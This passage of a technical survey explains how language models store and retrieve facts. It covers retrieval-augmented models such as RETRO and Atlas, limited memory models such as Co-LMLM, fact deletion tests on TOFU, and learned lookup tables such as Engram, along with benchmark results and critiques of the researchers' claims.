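These systems attracted attention because they matched models many times their size. With 7.5 billion parameters, RETRO predicted text better than Jurassic-1 (178 billion) and Gopher (280 billion) on most parts of the Pile, a varied collection of English text. The exceptions included mathematics problems and technical chat logs, where RETRO did no better than an ordinary model of similar size. Borgeaud and colleagues estimated that retrieval improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in parameters.

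Atlas, with 11 billion parameters, answered 42.4% of Natural Questions correctly after 64 examples, compared with 39.6% for PaLM, which had 540 billion. Izacard and colleagues fine-tuned Atlas on the examples, whereas PaLM had them in its prompt. On the MMLU examination questions, with five examples per subject, Atlas scored 47.9%, ahead of GPT-3 (43.9%) but well behind Gopher (60.0%) and Chinchilla (67.5%), which had 70 billion parameters. Retrieval made up for Atlas's smaller size much better on Natural Questions than on MMLU.

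All of these models are now obsolete, and parameter counts understate the size of the smaller ones because they leave out the database of text they search. Borgeaud and colleagues tested RETRO with a database of 1.75 trillion tokens. The comparisons still show that searchable text can supply facts that would otherwise take a great many parameters to store.

### Dividing text between training and the store

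A developer with a fixed amount of text can train on all of it or hold some back for the store. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off by training models of six sizes, from 30 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 100 billion tokens of web text. They built stores of up to 20 billion tokens from the same collection. In the main experiments, no document was in both the training set and the store. For each question, the system placed the five best-matching passages in the prompt.

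They fitted a formula to the loss on the correct answers for each of nine benchmarks:

$$L = P-\frac{C\,\log(1+\eta r)}{n^{\delta}\,s^{\zeta}}$$

Here n is the number of parameters in billions, r is the number of tokens in the store in billions, and s is the number of training tokens per parameter, divided by ten. P is the loss without a store, which falls as the model or its training set grows. The fraction is the benefit of retrieval. A positive δ means that smaller models benefit more, and a positive ζ means that models trained on fewer tokens per parameter benefit more. Singh and colleagues fitted the remaining constants, C and η, to the data.

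For Natural Questions, δ is 0.604, so a model a tenth of the size gains about 4 times as much from the store at the same number of training tokens per parameter. The value of ζ is 0.258, so ten times as much training cuts the gain by a factor of 1.8 for a model of a given size. Both values were positive on seven of the nine benchmarks. The formula's average error was 6.3% on combinations of model size and training length left out of the fit. It was about as accurate when predicting the 3-billion-parameter model from the smaller ones, but far less accurate for the smallest model.

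With a retrieval store of one token per model parameter, models typically got 91% of the largest gain that Singh and colleagues observed. Stores up to 20 times larger added little.

When the store held documents from the model's own training set instead of new text, models with at least 728 million parameters still kept 72% to 92% of the benefit. Like the kNN-LM's gain from its own training text, this suggests that much of retrieval's value comes from giving the model access to what it has seen but can't reliably produce.

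To compare retrieval with training, Singh and colleagues asked how many extra training tokens would lower the loss as much as the store did. If a billion-token store matches 3 billion extra training tokens, each stored token replaces three. A stored token replaced less than one training token in models trained on fewer than about five tokens per parameter, or 5 billion tokens for a model with a billion parameters. In models trained on more, each stored token replaced several. The store's benefit shrinks with more training, but the benefit of further training shrinks faster.

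Whether small or large models gain more from retrieval depends on the measure. On the six multiple-choice benchmarks with usable accuracy results, retrieval raised accuracy most for larger and more heavily trained models, but on five of the six it lowered the loss on the correct answer most for smaller ones. The pattern changes when the measure includes the wrong options. For example, a passage about bridges might make every plausible year more probable, which lowers the loss on the right year without making it the most probable option. Larger models seem better at using a passage to choose between the options. Accuracy is the more useful measure for a developer who cares about correct answers.

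The effect of retrieval also depends on the task. Asked when the first Australian prime minister was elected, a model answered 1977 without retrieval and 1901 with it. On the GSM8K word problems, retrieval made little difference, even when Singh and colleagues put the correct answer into the search query. The problems already contain the facts needed to solve them, and the search mostly returned worksheets, forum posts and product listings. A text store can therefore replace parameters that would otherwise hold facts, but these results give no evidence that it can replace the parameters that do the calculating.

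Retrieval uses computation and context space that a token count doesn't measure. Singh and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model to index the text. The largest index took about a quarter as much computation as training their 3-billion-parameter model, but for the smallest model, indexing took nearly 12 times as much as training. Five retrieved passages could fill the models' whole context window.

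The study's models were trained on much less data relative to their size than is now common. The most heavily trained one used 150 tokens per parameter, compared with nearly 1,900 for the 8-billion-parameter model in Morris and colleagues' example. The fitted trend suggests that retrieval would improve the loss on correct answers less in such a model, but the accuracy results suggest the opposite, so the benefit at that scale remains uncertain.

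### How much of the gain is copying

Retrieval can lower perplexity simply by finding a near-copy of the test text. Borgeaud and colleagues checked for this by testing RETRO on chunks that shared fewer than eight consecutive tokens with any retrieved passage. RETRO still beat an ordinary model, and they concluded that it had learned to generalise from what it retrieved.

Norlund, Doostmohammadi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers*, disputed this after rebuilding a smaller RETRO and examining single tokens instead of chunks. They grouped the test tokens by how many consecutive tokens ending at each one also appeared in a retrieved passage. Retrieval cut the loss by 11% overall, ranging from 3% on Wikipedia to 42% on computer code. Nearly all of the reduction came from tokens that overlapped with the retrieved text. On tokens with no overlap,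 retrieval made the predictions slightly worse on balance. Even short overlaps helped, so Borgeaud and colleagues' limit of eight tokens had not ruled out copying.

*Surface-Based Retrieval Reduces Perplexity of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2023) also found that RETRO's gain on a chunk correlated slightly more strongly with shared words (0.515) than with similarity of meaning (0.464).

This is good evidence that RETRO's lower perplexity does not reflect better inference, but weaker evidence against its usefulness as a memory. If a passage gives the year a bridge opened and the model repeats it, that year counts as an overlapping token, even though the store is meant to supply such facts. The analysis can't distinguish a useful fact from a stock phrase. Norlund and colleagues also had only about 2.5% as much text as the original project, and a larger store would contain more relevant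 passages.

A model may even learn to use retrieved text through its overlap with the training text. In *Studying the Role of Input-Neighbor Overlap in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Training Efficiency*, Doostmohammadi and Kuhlmann (2025) added RETRO's retrieval layers to a model with 345 million parameters and limited how many tokens the retrieved passages could share with each 64-token chunk during training. The model hardly learned to use retrieval when the limit was about half the chunk or less. It did learn with higher limits, and it also answered more of the Natural Questions correctly when given relevant passages. Adding paraphrases of the training text to the retrieved passages cut the data needed by about 40%. Training on near-copies therefore helped the model find answers in a passage, though this tests reading rather than reasoning.

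### Why better recall may not improve reasoning

Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024), in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, asked whether a kNN-LM's lower perplexity makes it better at other tasks. They added stores to three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and tested them on 22 data sets. One store held 610 million tokens of Wikipedia, news and reviews, and the other held 200 million tokens of mathematics textbooks. These are some of the results for Llama 2 7B:

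| Test | No store | General store | Mathematics store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on Wikipedia (lower is better) | 10.63 | 9.74 | 11.33 |
| Natural Questions | 23.18 | 22.53 | 21.14 |
| HotpotQA (combining facts from two articles) | 22.72 | 22.53 | 21.26 |
| GSM8K word problems | 14.83 | 12.05 | 13.48 |
| Customer reviews, positive or negative | 74.55 | 76.95 | 73.70 |

Geng and colleagues conclude that the stores help with tasks that need only pattern matching and hurt reasoning. The claim about reasoning is too strong for most of their results, since many of the losses are under one percentage point. The benefits on pattern-matching tasks were also uneven, and most of Mistral 7B's scores on them moved by less than half a point. The results do show that lower perplexity brought no general improvement in reasoning.

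Adding retrieval sometimes turned a correct answer into a wrong one. When asked for the largest supermarket chain in the UK, the model alone correctly answered Tesco. The store contained the phrase "supermarket giant Asda", and the combined system answered Asda. In a counting problem, the model alone correctly added three violins, three trombones, a flute and four trumpets to get 11. The retrieved neighbours contained numbers from unrelated calculations, and the combined system answered 10.

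Better search would have solved only part of the problem. When Geng and colleagues made sure that the right answer was among the neighbours, accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 23.6% to just 46.4%, even though perplexity fell from 113 to 9. The mixing formula partly explains this. Suppose λ is 0.2, within the range they used, and every neighbour has the right token. If the network gives that token a probability of 0.05 and a wrong one 0.5, the mixture gives them 0.24 and 0.40. The right token becomes nearly five times as probable, which greatly improves perplexity, but the wrong token is still more probable, so the system gives the wrong answer.

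This objection applies mainly to kNN-LMs, where the lookup bypasses the network's computation. A model that reads the retrieved text can compare two passages or carry a number into the next step. *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks* (2025) tested such models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, using a large and varied store called CompactDS. Retrieval improved scores on every benchmark and at every model size. This result fits Singh and colleagues' finding that larger models gain more accuracy from retrieval, and suggests that some earlier failures came from narrow stores and small models.

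Higher benchmark scores with retrieval do not show that retrieval improves the reasoning itself. One of the benchmarks, GPQA Diamond, also tests scientific knowledge, so a model that reasoned no better with a text store would still score higher if the store supplied a missing fact.

### The facts that remain in the parameters

None of these systems removes the facts the network has already stored. A kNN-LM leaves the network's parameters unchanged. Borgeaud and colleagues also converted ordinary models to RETRO by freezing the existing parameters and training only the new layers, so the converted model is identical to the original when retrieval is off. Even the RETRO models they trained with retrieval from the start performed almost as well as ordinary models when retrieval was off. Atlas also stores knowledge in its parameters, and *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric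 Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models* (2024) describes how it falls back on this knowledge when the retrieved passages are poor.

Training with retrieval may reduce how much a model stores. *More Room for Language* (2024) found that models trained this way learned less about the world and more about syntax, and that the difference was greater in larger models. This gives some support to the idea that keeping facts outside a network frees it to learn other things. But the experiments covered only models that fill in missing words, and an improvement in syntax does not show an improvement in reasoning. The models also still learned some facts.

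Adding a store therefore gives a model more memory but removes none from its parameters. Deleting a document from the store doesn't delete what the network learned from it, and correcting an entry can leave the old version in the parameters, where it may still influence the answer. Holding documents back from training, as Singh and colleagues did, keeps a fact out of the parameters only if no training document mentions it, so a common fact like the capital of France would be in both the store and the parameters.

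Some developers are moving knowledge from retrieved text into parameters so that the system doesn't have to search when it answers. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) trains a separate set of parameters to reproduce the effect of retrieved text on a model's predictions. This keeps the added knowledge apart from the main network, as learned tables also do, but the main network still has all the facts it had before. Developers have to change how they train the main network to keep facts out of it.

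## Training a model to look facts up instead of storing them

An ordinary language model has to predict the facts in its training text, so memorising them improves its predictions. A limited memory language model trains on text in which a program has inserted each specific fact just before the place where the model has to predict it. The model can then copy the fact, so memorising it would do little to improve its predictions.

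### Looking facts up in a table

*Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2025) uses a sentence giving Napoleon's date of birth, birthplace and mother to explain which facts to move into a database. The model should learn that people have a birthplace and a mother, because knowing this helps with many other sentences. The particular date and names help with hardly any others, so they can go into the database. The final version, *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2026), gives the full method and results.

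The database stores each fact as an entity, a relation and a value, such as "Napoleon, birth date, August 15, 1769". Zhao and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to annotate a small set of passages in this format, then trained a smaller annotator on them. The smaller model extracted 54.6 million facts from about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. It also inserted the lookups into the text, so "Napoleon was born on" is followed by a query for Napoleon's birth date, the value from the database, and then the original "August 15, 1769".

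The training loss is the usual one, except that it skips the values from the database:

$$L(\theta)=-\sum_t m_t\,\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and mₜ is 0 for tokens that the database supplied and 1 for all others. The loss still includes the date in the original sentence, but the model can copy that date from the database value just before it. The loss also includes the query, so the model learns when to write one and what to put in it. In use, when the model writes a query, a program finds the closest match in the database and inserts its value.

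Zhao and colleagues trained models with up to 382 million parameters. The largest scored 31.9% on FactScore, which measures the share of claims in a generated biography that a trusted source supports. An ordinary model trained on the same text scored 14.0%. On PopQA questions about rarely viewed Wikipedia subjects, Zhao's model scored 50.8% and the ordinary model scored 22.7%.

They also tried moving only some of the facts, starting with those hardest for an ordinary model to learn. Moving the harder half raised a smaller model's FactScore from 10.1% to 26.1%, and moving the rest raised it to 30.6%. Most of the benefit therefore came from the harder half, which is mainly rare or very specific facts.

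Writing queries in words causes problems because annotators name the same relation in different ways. The database has 8.5 million distinct relations, and each appears about six times on average. Searching by similarity can connect "birthday" to "birth date", but it can also return the wrong kind of value. In one generated biography of the footballer Ko Itakura, the model queried the year Itakura joined a club. The database returned the club's name, and the model generated a year, 2013, that didn't come from the database. Many facts, such as the reasons for a decision, also don't fit the database's format.

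The method also requires more computation and time. The added queries made training take 1.72 times as much computation as ordinary training on the same text. Annotating the text took about another 1.5 times as much, though developers need to do this only once. The finished model took 2.2 times as long to generate each token.

### Searching with the model's internal state

*Co-LMLM*, which an overlapping team released in July 2026, replaces the written query with a vector. Like a kNN-LM, the model searches with its hidden state, the vector it computes for the text so far. The store it searches holds short pieces of ordinary text.

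Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, annotated 60,000 documents, and the researchers trained two small models to annotate the rest. One marks the spans that state facts, and the other writes a question and a reworded answer for each span. The question may use only information that comes before the fact in the document, because the model that looks up the fact will have only that information when it does so.

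The annotation instructions call for details that someone might type into a search engine, and exclude common knowledge. They give "Paris is the capital of France" as an example of a sentence to leave unmarked. The date of the Battle of Gettysburg does go into the store. Even this design therefore deliberately leaves some facts in the parameters.

Training combines the masked loss with a contrastive loss, which teaches the model to search. At the marker that opens a lookup, the hidden state gives a query vector q. Training moves q towards kᵢ, the vector for the matching question, and away from the vectors for questions about other facts. In its standard form, this loss is

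$$L_{\text{search}}=-\log\frac{\exp\!\big(\mathrm{sim}(q,k_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\!\big(\mathrm{sim}(q,k_j)/\tau\big)}$$

where sim measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, with a maximum of 1, and the sum runs over the matching question and the others. The full training loss is the masked loss plus 0.25 times this one.

The temperature τ, set at 0.07, amplifies small differences in similarity. If q has a similarity of 0.8 to the right question, 0.6 to a related one and 0.3 to an unrelated one, the fraction is about 0.95 and the loss is small. With τ at 1, the fraction would be only 0.41, and the model would have difficulty distinguishing a person's date of birth from their date of death.

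### One sentence from annotation to use

One of the annotated examples in *Co-LMLM* begins: "Stefan Gierowski (21 May 1925 – 14 August 2022) was a Polish painter". The annotator marks "21 May 1925" as a fact. It attaches the question "When was Stefan Gierowski born?" and the reworded answer "May 21, 1925". The start of the training text then looks like this:

| Piece of text | Where it comes from | Counted in the text loss? |
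|---|---|---|
| Stefan Gierowski ( | original sentence | yes |
| marker that opens a lookup | annotator | yes |
| May 21, 1925 | reworded answer | no |
| 21 May 1925 | original sentence | yes |

The loss on the marker trains the model to put a lookup there, and the contrastive loss trains it to match its hidden state at the marker to the question about Gierowski's birth. The loss on the last piece trains it to restate what the lookup returned. Because the two versions of the date differ in form, the model has to learn to fit a fact into its own sentence.

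When the finished model writes about Gierowski, it produces the opening marker after the bracket. The system compares the model's hidden state with the entries in the store and picks the closest one if the similarity is at least 0.7. The system then inserts "May 21, 1925" and a closing marker, and the model continues with "21 May 1925". If no entry is similar enough, the model continues without one. The researchers removed the inserted text before scoring the tests.

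The full sentence contains four more facts: the date of death, nationality, profession and artistic movement. With so many lookups, the speed of each one matters. Forming a query from the hidden state takes about 2.2 milliseconds, compared with 28.6 milliseconds in a version of the system that writes out a question first. That version also scored lower on SimpleQA's short factual questions, with 7.5% against 21.7%. The researchers suggest that querying from the hidden state makes better use of the context than writing a short question does.

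### Results for models of the same size

The researchers trained an ordinary model with 360 million parameters on the same Wikipedia text. They also rebuilt the earlier system with a better annotator and the same network and training settings, so that differences in results would come from the method.

| Test | Ordinary model | Rebuilt table version | Co-LMLM | Co-LMLM, store off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
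| TriviaQA (general quiz questions) | 7.5 | 15.6 | 31.4 | 6.0 |
| PopQA (rare subjects) | 16.2 | 26.6 | 46.5 | 13.5 |
| SimpleQA | 0.3 | 5.6 | 21.2 | 0.7 |
| T-REx (completing factual statements) | 46.3 | 47.4 | 47.4 | 27.4 |
| FactScore (biographies) | 10.0 | 22.9 | 34.2 | 18.7 |
| Language understanding, average of five tests | 41.8 | 42.1 | 40.6 | not tested |

Perplexity on a set of encyclopedia articles was 10.5 for Co-LMLM and 14.0 for the ordinary model. This measure somewhat favours Co-LMLM, because it uses the annotator's lookup positions and doesn't test whether the model would have started a lookup there. Co-LMLM still did better than the ordinary model on a deliberately harsh version that penalises it for failing to predict the lookup markers.

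The gains were largest on obscure facts, which fits the earlier evidence that a small model stores these poorly. On T-REx, Co-LMLM's lead was within the margin of error. The ordinary model had already learned many of the facts in T-REx, so the store mostly replaced knowledge that the model could hold in its parameters.

In this pair of models, the one with a store was slightly worse at language understanding. In a second pair, trained on educational web pages as well as Wikipedia, the average scores were 55.1% with a store and 55.0% without. Zhao and colleagues argue that moving facts out of the model frees capacity for language and reasoning, but neither set of experiments shows such a gain on general tests. The models may be too small for these tests to detect one, since random guessing already averages 30.7%. None of the tests requires long chains of reasoning either.

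### Whether the facts stayed out of the parameters

A model could use a store and still memorise everything in it. To test for this, the researchers blocked the marker that starts a lookup, so Co-LMLM had to answer from its parameters. Its T-REx score fell to 27.4%, below the ordinary model's 46.3%, although both had trained on the same text. This is the clearest sign that masking kept facts out of the parameters. The gaps on TriviaQA and PopQA were much smaller, but the ordinary model could answer few of those questions. When the models had also trained on web pages, Co-LMLM without its store scored 9.2% on TriviaQA, about half the ordinary model's 18.6%.

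Blocking the marker also puts the model in an unfamiliar situation, since in training a lookup came before nearly every specific fact, and this could cause some of the drop. Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by tracking, during training on facts about invented authors, how well a model could predict each value before the database supplied it. The loss on these values fell quickly in ordinary training and stayed high with masking.

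Not all of the remaining 27.4% is memorised detail. One T-REx item asks for the occupation of an Indian born in 1968, and the expected answer, "actor", is a reasonable guess. But the model surely does store some facts. In a check of 790 annotations, 76% were fully correct, and the annotators missed 19 of 723 real facts. Some of the faulty questions revealed a fact that came later in the document, and the researchers say that such leaks put factual knowledge into the parameters. Zhao and colleagues add that a model needs some world knowledge to ask useful questions.

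FactScore doesn't fit the pattern, since Co-LMLM scored 18.7% with the store off and the ordinary model scored 10.0%. This may be because FactScore measures the share of claims that are correct, so a model that makes vaguer claims can score higher without knowing more.

### Comparisons with larger models and with ordinary retrieval

The version of Co-LMLM trained on web pages scored 21.7% on SimpleQA, about level with GPT-4o mini and above Claude Sonnet 4.5. Those two models answered from their parameters alone, while Co-LMLM had an index of 240 million entries. At the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, its 360 million parameters could store only 3 bits per entry. The index's compressed search vectors alone take up about 58 gigabytes, some 80 times as much as the network's parameters in a 16-bit format. The result therefore shows that a small model can use a large index,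 but outscoring other models this way doesn't make it as capable as they are.

A fairer comparison gives the ordinary model something to read. The researchers put four Wikipedia passages, found by keyword search, in front of each question. All three systems in this table use 360-million-parameter models trained on Wikipedia and web pages:

| System | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA | T-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
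| Ordinary model with passages | 42.5 | 33.9 | 15.3 | 86.4 |
| Co-LMLM | 36.9 | 50.6 | 21.7 | 54.5 |
| Co-LMLM with passages | 48.8 | 51.8 | 27.8 | 86.5 |

Co-LMLM did better than ordinary retrieval on obscure subjects and worse on the other two tests. Zhao and colleagues found a similar split with T-REx, and point out that its statements come from Wikipedia, so a search of Wikipedia almost always finds the answer. The comparison favours Co-LMLM because the ordinary model had no training in using retrieved passages, which Izacard and colleagues had found makes a very large difference. The case for Co-LMLM over ordinary retrieval therefore depends more on control over the facts available to the model than on accuracy.

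Nearly all of these tests cover the kind of facts found in Wikipedia. An index built only from Wikipedia worked poorly on ordinary web pages. Adding entries from the web training text brought the index to 2.2 billion entries and lowered perplexity substantially.

### Missed lookups and wrong ones

A model that looks facts up must recognise when a question requires a lookup. When asked who wrote the screenplay of the film *Mary's Ankle*, Co-LMLM looked up the year, the genre and the director, but not the screenwriter. When the researchers forced a lookup before the answer, the model found the right name. Forcing a lookup on every question raised the web-trained model's score from 36.9% to 43.3% on TriviaQA and from 21.7% to 27.6% on SimpleQA.

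On the 1,399 PopQA questions, forcing lookups corrected 101 answers but made 63 right answers wrong. Finding the right entry was also a bigger problem on these questions than deciding when to search. Of 45 errors the researchers examined, 32 came from lookups that returned the wrong fact and 12 from lookups that were missing or about something else. The model had the right fact and failed to use it in only one case. Some questions couldn't be answered as written. One asked who wrote *Rage*, for example, but at least five books have that title.

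A similarity search always has a closest match, even when the store lacks the fact. Co-LMLM handles this with its fixed threshold. *Mixture-of-Memories* (2026) adds a store to a model with frozen parameters and uses a gate that determines whether the retrieved answer is used. The base model keeps the facts it had already learned, so the gate addresses the search problem without limiting what the parameters hold.

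### Tracing, editing and deleting facts

When facts are in a readable store, a developer can see which entry a statement came from and correct a wrong entry without retraining the model. Each entry in *Mixture-of-Memories* also lists its source. In all of these systems, though, some statements can't be traced to an entry, because the model can add a detail that no entry supplied, such as the year in Itakura's biography, or generate text from its parameters when a search fails.

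Developers can also give one model different stores for different jobs. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant chain's customer-service system, which does not need to answer questions about prescription medicine. lil-lab's *CoLMLM-360M-FW*, the released version of the web-trained model, comes with a separate index to download. For organisations that already have a database, *KARLA* (2026) generates training examples from it instead of extracting facts from text.

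A useful edit should also change the answers that depend on the edited fact. If someone changes the country where an author lives, the answer to "What is the capital of the country where the author lives?" should change. Zhao and colleagues tested this with questions that need several lookups in a row. They trained a model with 382 million parameters on 5,334 of these questions, and it answered 69.6% of another 1,000 correctly using an edited database. The best competing method, applied to a model with 7 billion parameters, had scored 61.8%. The benchmark supplied a database containing every necessary fact, so the model would probably score lower with an automatically built one.

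For deletion, both teams used TOFU, a test built on 200 invented authors with 20 questions about each. A model first learns about all of them and then has to forget 5%, or ten authors. The ideal result is a model that behaves as if it had never seen those ten, and still knows the others. A statistical test compares its answers with those of a model trained without them. A p-value above 0.05 means that the test couldn't tell the two apart. Utility measures how well the model still answers other questions, on a scale from 0 to 1. These are some of the results that Zhao and colleagues report:

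| Model or method | Utility | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, nothing removed | 0.60 | 10⁻¹³ |
| Ordinary model trained without the ten authors | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Gradient ascent (training to raise the loss on the ten authors) | 0.00 | 10⁻¹¹⁹ |
| NPO (training the model away from the old answers) | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| Limited memory model, 1 billion parameters | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| Limited memory model, 382 million parameters | 0.43 | 0.70 |

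NPO passed the forgetting test but reduced the ordinary model's utility by a quarter. For the limited memory models, the researchers just deleted the database entries about the ten authors. Both models passed, and their utility was almost unchanged. Comparing their utility with the ordinary model's is harder, because two of the three components of utility are calculated differently for models with lookups. The *Co-LMLM* model also passed after entries were deleted, with no further training.

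If masking has kept a fact out of the parameters, deleting its entry from the database removes it from the whole system, whereas switching off the neurons set aside for a source leaves the information in the network.

Deletion is easier on TOFU than it would be in practice, though. TOFU describes fictional authors, so nothing about them appears elsewhere in the training text, and Zhao and colleagues assumed that their database covered all the facts about these authors. A real person's date of birth might appear in many documents and so have many database entries, all of which someone would have to find. If the annotator missed a mention, the model could also have stored the fact in its parameters.

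## Learned lookup tables inside the model

A limited memory language model stores its facts as human-readable text, but someone has to annotate the training text first, and the trained model has to search its store repeatedly as it writes. Learned lookup tables need no annotation. Like an external store, they are separate from the network's main computation, but they hold trained vectors, as an ordinary network does. The model reads only a few rows for each token, so the table can grow very large without slowing the model much.

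### Searching a million keys with two thousand comparisons

A feed-forward layer works rather like a table of keys and values, but it compares its input with every key. In 2019, Guillaume Lample and colleagues introduced product-key memory, which finds the best-matching keys without comparing them all. It splits the query vector into two halves, q₁ and q₂, and keeps a list of half-keys for each. Every pair of half-keys, aᵢ and bⱼ, has its own trained value, and the pair's score is

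$$s_{ij}=q_1\cdot a_i+q_2\cdot b_j$$

Two lists of 1,000 half-keys can index a million values, because each pair of half-keys, one from each list, points to a value. The model makes only 2,000 comparisons, one for each half-key, and adds two half-key scores to get a pair's score. To find the ten best pairs, it takes the ten best half-keys from each list and checks their 100 combinations. No pair outside those 100 can score higher than the ten best, because replacing a half-key with a higher-scoring one always raises the total.

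*Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues, 2026) describes product-key memory as a sparser kind of mixture of experts. *Memory Layers at Scale* (2024) added this type of memory to some of a transformer's feed-forward layers and improved its scores on factual tests. In both designs, the model must compute a query before it can search the memory, while a later design takes the address directly from the text.

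### How Engram looks up a phrase

Much of any text consists of names and set phrases whose meaning hardly depends on what surrounds them. An ordinary transformer still works out each one afresh, over several layers. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, propose storing the result instead. Their module, Engram, comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek and Peking University, and works in five steps:

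1. Normalise. Engram merges tokens that differ only in details such as capitals, accents or a leading space. This cuts a vocabulary of about 129,000 tokens by 23%, to about 99,000.
2. Hash. At each position, it takes the last two tokens and the last three. Nearly ten billion pairs are possible, too many for a row each, so a fixed formula (a hash function) turns each pair into the number of one of about 2.26 million rows. More than 4,000 possible pairs therefore share each row. Engram has eight tables for each length, all with different formulas, so two phrases that share a row in one table hardly ever share one in the others.
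3. Join. The 16 rows, each with 80 numbers, form one vector e of 1,280 numbers.
4. Gate. The model compares e with h, its internal state at that position, and scales the retrieved material accordingly.
5. Add. After a small step that mixes in material from a few earlier positions, the model adds the result to its internal state and carries on as usual.

The gate is a number between 0 and 1:

$$\alpha=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{norm}(h)\cdot \mathrm{norm}(W_K e)}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

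The trained matrix W_K turns e into a key, and another trained matrix, W_V, turns e into the value W_V e, which the model multiplies by α. The function "norm" rescales a vector to a standard length, d is the number of entries in h, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. In the main experiment, d is 2,560. If one ignores some trained scaling factors, the gate is then 0.5 when state and key are unrelated, about 0.93 when their cosine similarity is 0.05, and about 0.07 when it is −0.05, so a slight mismatch is enough to suppress a row that belongs to another phrase.

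If each word in "Princess of Wales" is one token, Engram looks up "of wales" and "princess of wales" when the model reaches "Wales". The rows for "of wales" also serve "the north of Wales", so they can't be very specific, but the rows for "princess of wales" can encode that the phrase is a royal title. Cheng and colleagues plotted the gate in a trained model and found that it opened strongly at the end of this phrase, as well as at the end of "Alexander the Great" and "By the way". The lookup spans only three tokens, so in "Diana, Princess of Wales", attention still has to connect the title with Diana.

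For comparison, Cheng and colleagues reproduce an earlier analysis by Ghandeharioun and colleagues, who translated an ordinary language model's state at "Wales" into words, layer by layer. In the first two layers, the state stood for a country in the United Kingdom. By the fourth it stood for a title held by women, by the fifth for the title of the Prince of Wales's wife, and by the sixth for Diana. Engram can supply the title at the second layer. Cheng and colleagues did not repeat the analysis on their own model, so how much work Engram saves on this phrase is a guess.

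Because the row numbers depend only on the text, the system can fetch the rows before the network uses them. A mixture-of-experts model can't do this, since its router chooses experts based on the current internal state, which has to be computed first. Cheng and colleagues kept a 100-billion-parameter table in a computer's main memory, outside the graphics processor, and lost at most 2.8% of the speed.

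### Dividing parameters between experts and the table

For a fair test, adding a table must not make the model larger. Cheng and colleagues fixed the total number of parameters and the number active for each token, then divided the rest, the spare parameters, between the experts and the table. They did this for models with 5.7 billion and 9.9 billion parameters, about a tenth of them active.

At both sizes, the loss followed a U-shaped curve and was lowest when the table had 20–25% of the spare parameters. In the larger setting, it fell from 1.7248 with experts alone to 1.7109, or about 1.4% in perplexity. A model with 60% of the spare parameters in the table did about as well as one with no table. Beyond that, having fewer experts raised the loss more than the larger table lowered it, and Cheng and colleagues conclude that a table alone can't replace computation that depends on context.

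When the network stayed fixed and only the table grew, by up to about 13 billion parameters, the loss fell by a similar amount each time the number of rows doubled. The optimum of 20–25% therefore applies to a fixed budget, and a developer with cheap memory might choose a much larger table.

### Reasoning gained more than recall

Cheng and colleagues then trained full-sized models, each with 3.8 billion active parameters, on 262 billion tokens. The first had 72 experts to choose from. The second had 55, and the freed parameters went into a lookup table of 5.7 billion parameters. The third kept the 55 experts and enlarged the table to 18.5 billion parameters.

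| Test | Experts only (26.7 billion in total) | With table (26.7 billion) | With larger table (39.5 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (rare subjects) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| TriviaQA | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| MMLU | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 37.8 | 40.8 | 38.4 |

The memory module raised scores on the reasoning tasks in BBH by 5.0 points and on the rare facts in PopQA by only 0.2, although one would expect it to help most with recall. The PopQA result makes sense if storage depends on total parameters, as it did for memorised phone books and for obscure facts in open models. The first two models had the same total, so they had about the same room for facts. PopQA scores rose further only when the larger table added parameters.

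Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. HumanEval has 164 problems, so a gain of 3 points means solving five more problems. The model with the larger table lost most of that gain. Cheng and colleagues attribute such reversals to too little training for so large a table.

Their explanation for the gain in reasoning is that the table frees the early layers from rebuilding familiar phrases, which leaves more layers for everything else. They offer several pieces of evidence:

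- They converted the state after each layer into a prediction of the next token. With a table, the early layers' predictions were already much closer to the final one.
- They compared the internal states of the two 26.7-billion-parameter models. The fifth layer of the model with a table most resembled roughly the twelfth layer of the model without one.
- In a smaller model with 12 layers, a single table worked best at the second layer and worse the deeper they put it. At the first layer, the state had not yet gathered enough context for the gate.
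- They trained both models further on long texts, starting from points where their losses were equal. Asked to find several items hidden in a long text, the model with a table scored 97.0% and the other 84.2%. Cheng and colleagues reason that attention had less to do locally and could serve distant connections.

These results fit the explanation, but they don't directly link the saved layers to better reasoning. A table of short phrases predicts the next word well on its own, so it would bring early predictions closer to the final ones even if the later layers did nothing new. Cheng and colleagues also compared the internal states at the last token of named entities, where a phrase table should help most, so the shift from layer 5 to layer 12 may be much smaller elsewhere. A better test would measure whether the gain grows with the number of steps a problem needs. Trading experts for the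 table probably did little harm to reasoning, since extra experts help memorisation more than reasoning.

### Switching the table off

To find out what the trained model stored in its table, Cheng and colleagues set only the table's output to zero. The model kept 29–44% of its original scores on factual tests, with TriviaQA lowest, and 81–93% on reading comprehension tests. The curvature edit by Merullo and colleagues had also impaired factual recall more than reading comprehension, but the difference was much smaller.

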